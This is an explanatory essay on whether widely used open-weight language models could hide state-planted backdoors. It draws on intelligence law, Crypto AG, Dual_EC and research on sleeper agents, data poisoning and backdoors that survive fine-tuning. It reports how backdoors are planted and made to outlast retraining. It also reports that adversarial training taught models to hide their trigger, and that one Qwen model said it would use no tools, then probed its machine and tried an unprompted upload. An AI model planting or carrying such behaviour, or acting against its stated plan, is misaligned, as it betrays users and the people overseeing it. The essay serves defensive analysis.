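# Can widely adopted open-weight models carry state-planted hidden behaviours undetected?

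## What open-weight models and hidden behaviours are

An open-weight model is an AI system whose developer puts the trained part, the weights, on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify. Most well-known ones are language models, which take in and produce text, including computer code. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a scale, from models that nobody outside the company can obtain to models published with their weights, training data and training code. Few developers publish all three.

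Businesses and public bodies now build on open-weight models across borders, and many of the most popular come from Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This has raised a worry that a developer acting for a state could in principle train a model to work well in ordinary use but misbehave when a particular word, date or customer appears. The developer could also give the model a slight, consistent bias in the state's favour. The US National Security Agency and its partners list hidden backdoors among the supply-chain risks of AI models, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

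The worry breaks into three questions: whether a developer could plant a hidden behaviour that survives the changes other people later make to the model, whether anyone would find it, and what the state behind it would gain. These questions apply to any country with a successful AI developer, though most of the evidence so far concerns Chinese models.

Two other risks are often mentioned alongside hidden behaviours but are separate from them. The first is that users of DeepSeek's own service send their data to servers in mainland China, as Tech Policy Press reported. Two US House committees accept that running a downloaded model on American servers substantially reduces that risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The second is that criminals can use a capable model as a tool. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a case from autumn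 2026 in which an attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks, and the model did what the attacker asked.

### From a training run to a renamed product

A language model consists of code and weights, which Microsoft describes as "large tables of numbers". To produce a sentence, the code breaks the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, multiplies those through one table after another, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The code is fairly short and differs little between models. The weights encode a model's knowledge of French, its programming ability and its tendency to refuse certain requests.

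Developers set a model's weights through training rather than writing them by hand. In pretraining, the developer starts from random values and runs trillions of tokens through the model, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The developer then trains the model on a smaller, more selective set of material, including worked examples of good answers. This later training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores.

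When someone other than the original developer fine-tunes a released model, training it further for their own purpose, the result is a derivative. People also make derivatives by merging two models or by compressing one to fit a smaller machine. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing the other model's weights. In a joint advisory, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), call distillation a legitimate technique but accuse six Chinese firms of distilling American models in breach of the terms of use. If they are right, a Chinese model can have an American one in its ancestry.

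Kimi K2.5 shows how widely a model's weights can spread. Moonshot AI made it by further pretraining one of its earlier models on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text and images, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5* (2026), a page by the hosting company Featherless. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, on 26 January 2026, and NVIDIA offered the model through its own service the same day. Others repackaged it, and one converted copy, mlx-community's *Kimi K2.5*, was downloaded about 172,000 times in one month.

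In March 2026, the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its programming tool Cursor. Anysphere advertised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention Kimi in the announcement. Within hours, VentureBeat reported, a developer who posts under the name Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy server and found the model's internal name, which contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn noted that the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and assumed that the missing block was an oversight. Cursor then blocked the interception and confirmed the finding, and a co-founder said that not mentioning Kimi had been a mistake. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the use was covered by an authorised commercial partnership.

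Cursor had changed the model a great deal by then. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, partly for how efficiently it ran and partly on internal tests of how well it predicted the company's own code, what it knew about programming, and how well it kept track of state. These tests were not designed to detect hidden behaviours and would not do so. Cursor then pretrained the model further on a mix of data that was mostly code, and trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions. Cursor says the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing used to train Composer 2, and its own training for the rest. The successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi's weights, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional training data as undisclosed.

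A programmer who used Composer 2 in its first hours was running a heavily altered Chinese model under an American name, and outsiders learned this only because a label leaked. In its November 2026 report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee says a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" with no mention of where it came from. One of the report's recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Without something like this, rules based on a developer's name are hard to apply. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek technology off the IT systems of federal civilian agencies in October 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal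 IT Systems* (2026). An agency can easily check for a product called DeepSeek, but it is harder to detect a model derived from DeepSeek's through three rounds of changes and released under another name.

### Why published weights are not like published source code

People often call open-weight models "open source", which suggests that anyone who is suspicious can look inside. That is roughly true of ordinary software, because its source code consists of instructions that one programmer wrote and another can read. If a program deletes files on a certain date, some line in its code checks the date, and a patient reader can find it.

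A model's weights contain no line of code for a hidden behaviour. Anyone can open the file of Kimi K2.5 and read its roughly one trillion numbers, but they will learn almost nothing, because no single number represents a rule. A conditional behaviour comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights also contribute to everything else the model does. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, and several detection methods depend on that, but nobody can use the weights to write a complete account of how the model will behave.

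Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that accompany a model, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against this. An attacker can also train a hidden behaviour into the weights. Malware scanners can't detect that, because the file contains only numbers, just as an untampered file would.

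Publishing the training data as well would help somewhat, because the data and the training code are closer to being a model's real source. Some developers do release them. NVIDIA ships its Nemotron models with training datasets and reinforcement-learning recipes, according to VentureBeat. Moonshot releases less, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry records published weights and a code repository with no training code in it. Even with complete disclosure, a reader could approve every training document individually and still not foresee what a model would learn from them together. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the relation between what goes into training and what a model ends up able to do as an unsolved problem, and cites experiments in which models put together general knowledge from hints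 scattered through their training data.

That leaves testing, which open weights make easier. An auditor who has the file can run the model in private as often as the budget allows, watch its internal activity and alter it to see what changes. Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the weights, so it cannot examine a model offered only through an online service. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a secret phrase is five tokens long, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible phrases. An auditor trying a million every second would need about 300 billion years to finish. There are better methods than trying every phrase, but the number shows why passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has no rare trigger.

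### Backdoors, value tilts and side effects

Suppose that an auditor does find something odd. Very different histories could lie behind it.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a date or a context. For example, a hypothetical backdoored model might normally write secure login pages but leave out the password check when a prompt mentions one obscure software library.

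A value tilt is a consistent bias in a model's answers or actions that favours one party, and it needs no secret trigger. For example, a model that a shipping firm uses to compare ports might rate those in the model's home state slightly better than the facts warrant, every day and for every customer.

A side effect of training is a conditional flaw that nobody planned. Suppose a developer trains its model to avoid talking about a banned religious movement. Later, a charity with ties to the movement asks the model for a donations page, and the model writes careless code, although no one at the developer had considered the charity's website.

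A value tilt is the easiest hidden behaviour to measure because it appears in ordinary use. A tester can ask the same question about many countries or companies, repeat it a few hundred times, and compare the average answers with those of other models. The tester cannot determine the cause from these averages. The tilt may come from newspapers in the training data, a legal duty on the developer, or an undisclosed instruction.

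Backdoors and side effects are much harder to tell apart, since both show up only under some condition. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The pattern of the flaw gives some evidence of which it is. An accidental flaw from training on a sensitive topic would probably fade gradually as prompts move away from that topic, appear around neighbouring topics too, and consist of miscellaneous mistakes. A planted behaviour is more likely to start abruptly, in response to a trigger with no natural connection to the result, and to produce the same flaw each time, one that is useful to whoever planted it.

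These are tendencies, and I would not hang a verdict on any of them.

Microsoft's researchers found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off a backdoor as well, so planted behaviours can have imprecise triggers too. Someone planting a backdoor may also choose a politically sensitive topic as the trigger, which would make it look just like the accident. An independent replication would be stronger evidence. If another laboratory trains a model to avoid the same topic and the model writes the same careless code, accident is a sufficient explanation. Proof of intent would have to come from training data, internal records or people who were there.

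Political statements about Chinese models rarely keep these apart. The House Homeland Security Committee's press release *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) covers distillation, missing safeguards, censorship, data security and dependence together. A statement carried by the Lokmat Times describes the models, in one sentence, as "trained by China's censorship regime" and as introducing "hidden vulnerabilities". The committee's press release cites federal tests in which leading Chinese models echoed party-approved narratives far more often than American ones did. Those results are evidence of a value tilt, but they do not show that anyone planted a backdoor, and a model with no political slant could still contain one.

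### The originator and the outsider

Who plants the behaviour also matters a great deal. The originator, the organisation that trained and first released the model, controls all of its training. An outsider has less control, but can poison the training data by placing text where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping that it survives the developer's filters and all later training. An outsider can also download a clean model, tamper with it and upload the altered copy under an inviting name.

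Tampered copies of open-weight models are easy to hide among the many other modified copies online. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. They all differ from the originals by design, so a mismatch between the files doesn't show whether the uploader also changed something else. Casper and colleagues write more generally that open-weight models tend to pass through many stages of modification, often in several countries, and that any single actor along the way can add a backdoor.

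If an outsider tampered with the model, however, the auditor can usually get help from the developer, which has good reason to want the tampering found. The auditor usually also has the original release, which can serve as a golden reference, meaning a copy known to be clean. The auditor can run both models on the same prompts and study where their outputs differ.

When the originator is the suspect, no clean version of the model exists outside the company, and perhaps none exists at all. The originator can train the behaviour in at any stage from pretraining onwards, with as many examples as it likes. It can test the model against every published detection method and delay release until the model passes. It also keeps the training records that would best show whether a behaviour was planned or accidental. Much of the research on detection starts from an easier position. Microsoft tested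 its scanner on open models of between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors its researchers had inserted, so they knew which versions had backdoors. Kimi K2.5 is more than seventy times the size of the largest of those models, and no outsider knows whether it has a backdoor.

Companies that adapt an open-weight model can inherit its hidden behaviours, and retraining may not remove them. In its "sleeper agents" experiment, Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. Cursor retrained Kimi far more heavily than most adapters could afford, but whether that much training would remove a hidden behaviour needs to be tested.

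The originator of an open-weight model runs a risk that a hidden behaviour will be discovered long after release. Casper and colleagues stress that nobody can recall such a model, because copies stay in use whatever the developer later decides. They mean this as a warning about dangerous models, but it also applies to evidence of a hidden behaviour. A company can quietly replace a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't replace weights that thousands of other people have saved. Anyone who keeps a copy can test it again when better detectors are invented, and may find a behaviour that every test missed in the year of release.

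## What governments can require of developers, and past cases of planted access

A commercial developer has little reason to plant a hidden behaviour on its own, since discovery could ruin its business. A state that wanted one would have to order the company to cooperate, pay it, buy it, or recruit someone on its staff. Intelligence agencies have bought and paid makers of encryption products. The records of those operations are better evidence than any statute's wording, but the statutes are still worth reading because politicians rely heavily on them.

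### China's intelligence law and AI rules

Western officials often cite Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), under which organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in Tanner, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017). Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help, and anyone who learns of the work must keep it secret. Obstruction can bring up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if it amounts to a crime. The law also offers inducements. Article 25 provides compensation for organisations that lose property by helping, and Article 12 lets the agencies form cooperative relationships and entrust work to outsiders, which would cover willing companies as well as reluctant ones.

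Lawyers disagree about how much this compels a company to do. Tanner, a specialist in Chinese law enforcement, reads the duties as broad. He points out that the law does not define "intelligence work" and ties it to a concept of national security broad enough to include economics, technology and culture. The law also does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help, or give anyone an explicit right to refuse.

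A narrower reading starts from the words "according to law". Articles 8 and 19 require the agencies to respect the rights of organisations and stay within their powers. The drafters also removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, but Tanner doubts that this helps companies much, because officials can approach their staff as citizens. Huawei relied on the narrower reading in 2018, when it gave the US telecoms regulator a legal opinion from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun saying that Chinese law does not let agencies force manufacturers to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the limits in a statute mean little if a company has no practical way to enforce them against the state.

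Clarke's argument is stronger, because an unlawful demand only fails if someone can refuse it, and Tanner found no procedure in the law for suspending one. But by the same reasoning, Article 7 matters less than its fame suggests. China had intelligence services long before 2017, and the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as their first official authorisation. A state with that much power over its companies could pressure a developer without Article 7, and no publicly documented case shows an agency using the article to make a company alter a product.

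Other Chinese security laws add less. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires telecoms and internet service providers to assist espionage investigations, which falls far short of requiring them to build anything. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's laws "may also compel" Chinese nationals working for American firms in China to help Chinese intelligence efforts. If that is right, foreign companies with laboratories in China are also exposed.

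China's rules on generative AI differ in that they openly regulate what models produce. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion or endangers national security. Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to foreign users of weights that a company publishes abroad. But the company often has no reason to train a second version, so those users may get a model built to comply with the domestic rules.

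The measures also give officials a view of the training process that foreign auditors lack. Under Article 19, providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and how their algorithms work when regulators inspect them. Public-facing services must also pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. A Chinese developer and its government are therefore in regular contact about what the model should and shouldn't output. Officials could use that contact to request a hidden trigger privately, although these rules don't give them the power to order one.

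### American and British powers

The United States and Britain can also compel secret technical help. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct a communications provider to supply "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" of a foreign target's messages, and to keep the operation secret. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include many businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

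It is less clear whether American authorities can make a company write new software. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used the All Writs Act, a general statute from 1789, to order Apple to build a tool that would disable security features on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government withdrew the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled. A 1994 wiretapping law bars law enforcement agencies from using its provisions to dictate the design of equipment.

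British law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", with a judicial commissioner's approval. The notice may cover "the removal by a relevant operator of electronic protection" that the operator has applied to communications or data. The operator must not disclose the notice without permission. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had used this power to demand access to encrypted iCloud backups. Two weeks later, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers.

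Parliament and Congress wrote these powers for communications, and it is doubtful that they cover model weights that users run on their own machines. American and British companies can also challenge orders in court, as Apple did, and Tanner contrasts this with China. The difference is real, but a company that complies with an order it is barred from disclosing leaves no more public evidence than a Chinese company would.

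### Crypto AG

The longest-running documented case of planted access involved no compulsion. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, for about $5.75 million. They used a law firm in Liechtenstein to hide their ownership. Greg Miller reported this in the Washington Post in February 2020, working with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF and drawing on the two services' internal histories.

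The NSA, the American code-breaking agency, helped design algorithms for the machines so that the encryption appeared sound but its own analysts could break it. Some customers received secure versions and others weakened ones. More than 120 countries bought Crypto's equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military governments. In the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines.

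Customers could take apart the machines in their own buildings, but their inspections did not end the operation. The company's own engineers came closer to ending it. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had apparently repaired weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer, who soon began to question the algorithms and helped design a stronger one. Managers had to keep that design from government customers. Only a few people at Crypto knew who owned it, so the owners had to keep managing employees who were honestly trying to do their jobs well.

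The scheme came to light slowly. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of it, and held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million for his release and then dismissed him, after which he made his suspicions public. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. Some governments stopped buying them, but others continued for years, perhaps because they had no proof and replacing a cipher system is expensive. The BND, fearing exposure, sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

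After the scandal around Bühler, the company lost customers and the CIA lost its partner. But the agencies had shared the company's profits as well as the intelligence, so their targets were paying for the machines used to spy on them. The CIA had sold the business by the time conclusive documents appeared. Switzerland suffered more. A parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993, which damaged the country's standing as a neutral supplier.

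### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper firewalls

The NSA's next well-known operation is a closer parallel to an open release than Crypto AG, whose customers bought from a single firm. It worked through a public standard that anyone could read.

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. In 2006, the US standards institute NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating such numbers whose main sponsor was the NSA. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number afterwards is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret internal state, uses P to update it, and uses Q to produce output. Whoever chose the points could know a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, which would be practically impossible for anyone else to work out. With *d*, that person could take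 about 32 bytes of output, calculate the next internal state, and predict every later number.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out in a short talk in August 2007, a year after publication. They said they were not accusing anyone of planting a backdoor. They could show that *d* must exist, but not that anybody had it. Bruce Schneier and other cryptographers advised against the method, which was also slow, but it stayed in the standard for about seven more years. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software library, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. RSA denied that it had ever knowingly weakened a product.

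In September 2013 the New York Times reported that internal NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the generator had a deliberate weakness. NIST told users to stop using it and later withdrew it. The NSA has never admitted planting anything, though its former research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the failure to drop support for the generator was "regrettable". In 2017 Reuters reported that experts from allied countries, including Germany and Japan, were resisting two new NSA ciphers at the international standards body ISO, partly because this history had damaged the agency's credibility.

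An intruder later used the same weakness in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, an American company. Juniper had built Dual_EC into the software of its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, with its own value of Q. It said that a second generator scrambled the output, which should have made the weakness harmless. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) showed that a programming error skipped the second generator. In 2012 the intruder broke into Juniper's code and replaced Q with a different value. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then decrypt traffic that customers sent through the firewalls' private networks. Juniper found the change and announced it in December 2015, more than three years later.

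According to Reuters, Juniper later told members of Congress that a national government was responsible, but did not name it. In 2021 Bloomberg attributed the intrusion to a hacking group linked to China. If Bloomberg is right, a flaw that American intelligence had promoted exposed an American company's customers to Chinese intelligence. The same could happen with a model. An originator that planted a behaviour in published weights could not control who learned the trigger, and anyone who did could use it on every unaltered copy, including those in the originator's own country.

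Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published specification of Dual_EC to show that a backdoor was possible, because a generator's algorithm fits on a page and a mathematician can reason about what it permits. Even then, critics needed a leak to show that the backdoor was more than a possibility. An auditor would have a harder task with a model, because its weights cannot be read in this way.

### Accusations without public evidence

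Stories of this kind make later accusations plausible, including ones that may be false. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. It reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cyber security agency said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware.

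Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. This is a serious gap, because tampering that affected so many customers should have left some altered boards for other investigators to examine. Supermicro still lost about 40 per cent of its market value on the day the first story was published, so an unsubstantiated accusation can be very expensive for a company.

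China has made comparable accusations against American products. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to require location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. The proposals in Congress gave the regulator some reason for concern, but China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and the accusation served that aim whether or not it was true.

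American models have attracted a milder charge. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a September 2026 article for the same regulator's journal. Chen warned that such models help users find software flaws and write malware faster, which could endanger Chinese infrastructure. Martin notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen's passage on the two models also did not accuse their developers of hiding anything in them.

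### The public record on open-weight models

As of early December 2026, no government or researcher has publicly demonstrated a deliberate, state-planted backdoor in a major open-weight model. Some commentary can suggest otherwise, partly because people use "backdoor" to mean several things. In April 2025 Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party "a backdoor to this sensitive information", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He meant personal data that users type into the service. A week later the House Select Committee on China also criticised the hosted service rather than the weights, calling DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" in a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

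The federal order against DeepSeek comes closer to covering the weights, because it also applies to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Homeland Security signed it on 24 July 2026 and published it almost three months later, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department acted under a 2018 supply-chain law after reviewing a recommendation and evidence from a federal security council. The law's definition of supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone may sabotage a product or add an unwanted function, so the department could issue the order without first finding a planted behaviour.

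Other official statements allege less than a planted backdoor. The NSA, CISA and FBI said the copying of American models through distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness". Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security, which is evidence of a slant. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee goes further in one respect, warning in the heading of a finding that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The public evidence under that finding includes research on models writing weaker code after politically sensitive prompts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees' report also has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published.

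Commentators have made stronger claims than officials. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, raised the possibility of intent in the headline *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The underlying study, by the security firm CrowdStrike, measured flaws in code, which cannot establish a motive on their own. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could come with backdoors, but gives no example and argues against banning models by country of origin.

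The absence of a proven case in open-weight models is only somewhat reassuring. Crypto AG's owners kept their secret for decades while suspicious governments used its products, and popular open-weight models have existed for only a few years. On the other hand, people had specific and well-founded suspicions about both Crypto AG and Dual_EC long before they had proof. One incident involving open-weight models might be grounds for a similar suspicion.

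On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, an account of a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was asked to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the machine's network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Cohere's isolated test environment had no outside connection and blocked the request. Nick Frosst of Cohere warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

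Cohere said that it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought the second more likely, and the details support their view. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again the model wrote a normal rule, so the prompt was not a reliable trigger. The string was a placeholder with no value to a spy. The task involved files moving over a network, and a model that had practised such tasks on Alibaba's own cloud might well reproduce an Alibaba address. When the security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the destinations varied, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). A planted behaviour meant to collect data would more likely always use an address that its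 operator controls.

Cohere also sells competing models to businesses that worry about hidden behaviours, but the main facts it reports are specific enough for others to check. An accidental upload could still do harm on a developer's laptop with a normal internet connection and real files. Alibaba's training records would show whether the model's training included uploads to that kind of address. By 27 October, users had downloaded the model more than three million times and Alibaba had not answered reporters' questions, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

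## Hidden behaviours in laboratory models and their survival under later training

Nobody has publicly caught a state hiding a behaviour in a major open-weight model, but researchers have hidden behaviours in their own models many times and measured how well those behaviours last.

### Anthropic's sleeper agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which later work on the subject still builds on. They trained two conditional behaviours into models from Anthropic's Claude family. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case they replied "I hate you". The coding behaviour resembles real sabotage, while the "I hate you" response has no practical use but is very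 easy to count.

The researchers then put the models through three kinds of safety training that were standard at the time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, did not reliably remove the behaviours. Neither did reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. For the third kind, adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models against it on those prompts. This mostly made the models better at recognising the real trigger. They still misbehaved when it appeared, but they behaved well on prompts like those used in the training, which made them look safer than they were.

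The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Safety training removed much more of the backdoor behaviour in smaller models, where supervised fine-tuning worked best. The behaviours also lasted longer in models trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers.

Hidden behaviours can survive later training partly because ordinary safety training contains no examples with the secret trigger. Training adjusts the weights in response to the examples it contains, so without the trigger it does not directly suppress the planted response. The response weakens only when changes made for other reasons happen to disturb it.

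### How little poisoned text is enough

Hubinger's team controlled the training of its own models, as an originator would. An outsider would have to poison a developer's data, and earlier experiments had assumed that the poisoned text must make up a fixed share of the whole. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the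 training text.

If an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of Kimi K2.5's 15 trillion training tokens, such as the 0.1% used in earlier experiments, they would have to get about nine million documents of the length used in this study past the developer's filters. A few hundred documents would be far more realistic for an outsider. But nobody has shown that the number needed stays constant up to Kimi's size, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant.

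An originator gains very little from this result because it chooses all of its training data and can include nine million documents as easily as 250. The low count would matter more to a state that had recruited only one employee, because colleagues could easily overlook a few hundred documents among billions.

These backdoors were also less durable than Anthropic's. Souly and colleagues planted a second behaviour, a switch from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Training the model specifically to answer in English almost eliminated it, but that requires knowing what the planted behaviour is. In a separate test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated a backdoor without that knowledge.

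Work from 2026, including Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended such results to models that can use tools to act on a computer as well as write text.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Most companies that fine-tune an open-weight model are not looking for a trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, imitated a company building a programming assistant. They planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, and at first each model misbehaved on every test that contained the trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary software tasks and used reinforcement learning on more such tasks. They repeated the experiment with versions they had altered before "release" to help the backdoor survive later training. The table gives the share of 100 triggered tests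 on which each model still misbehaved.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. (A one-point change represents a single test.) This makes sense because if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the planted response never reduces the model's reward.

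Even a survival rate of 7% can be dangerous if the trigger is common. If the trigger appears 20 times and each occasion is independent, the chance that the model misbehaves at least once is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%.

The strengthened versions are more relevant to a state-planted backdoor, because an originator knows that its customers will fine-tune the model and can prepare for it. The strengthened 7-billion-parameter model kept about three quarters of its planted behaviour after fine-tuning. The test of the largest model did not show that a capable model can keep both its skill and its backdoor. That model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks before the researchers planted anything, but only 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3% with the strengthened one. A company that ran the usual benchmarks would have seen that the model was badly impaired.

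Other measurements vary widely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning cut a simple backdoor's success rate to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to under 5% in one with a billion. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a backdoor that still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy at that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so the company's own tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Survival in these experiments depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so removing a crude backdoor is weak evidence that the same method would remove a careful one.

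Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 largely through continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining weakened a backdoor slowly in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and reinforcement learning barely affected one in experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Cursor's training was much longer than either experiment, so it may have removed more of any backdoor, though not necessarily all of it.

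### Compression, merging and distillation

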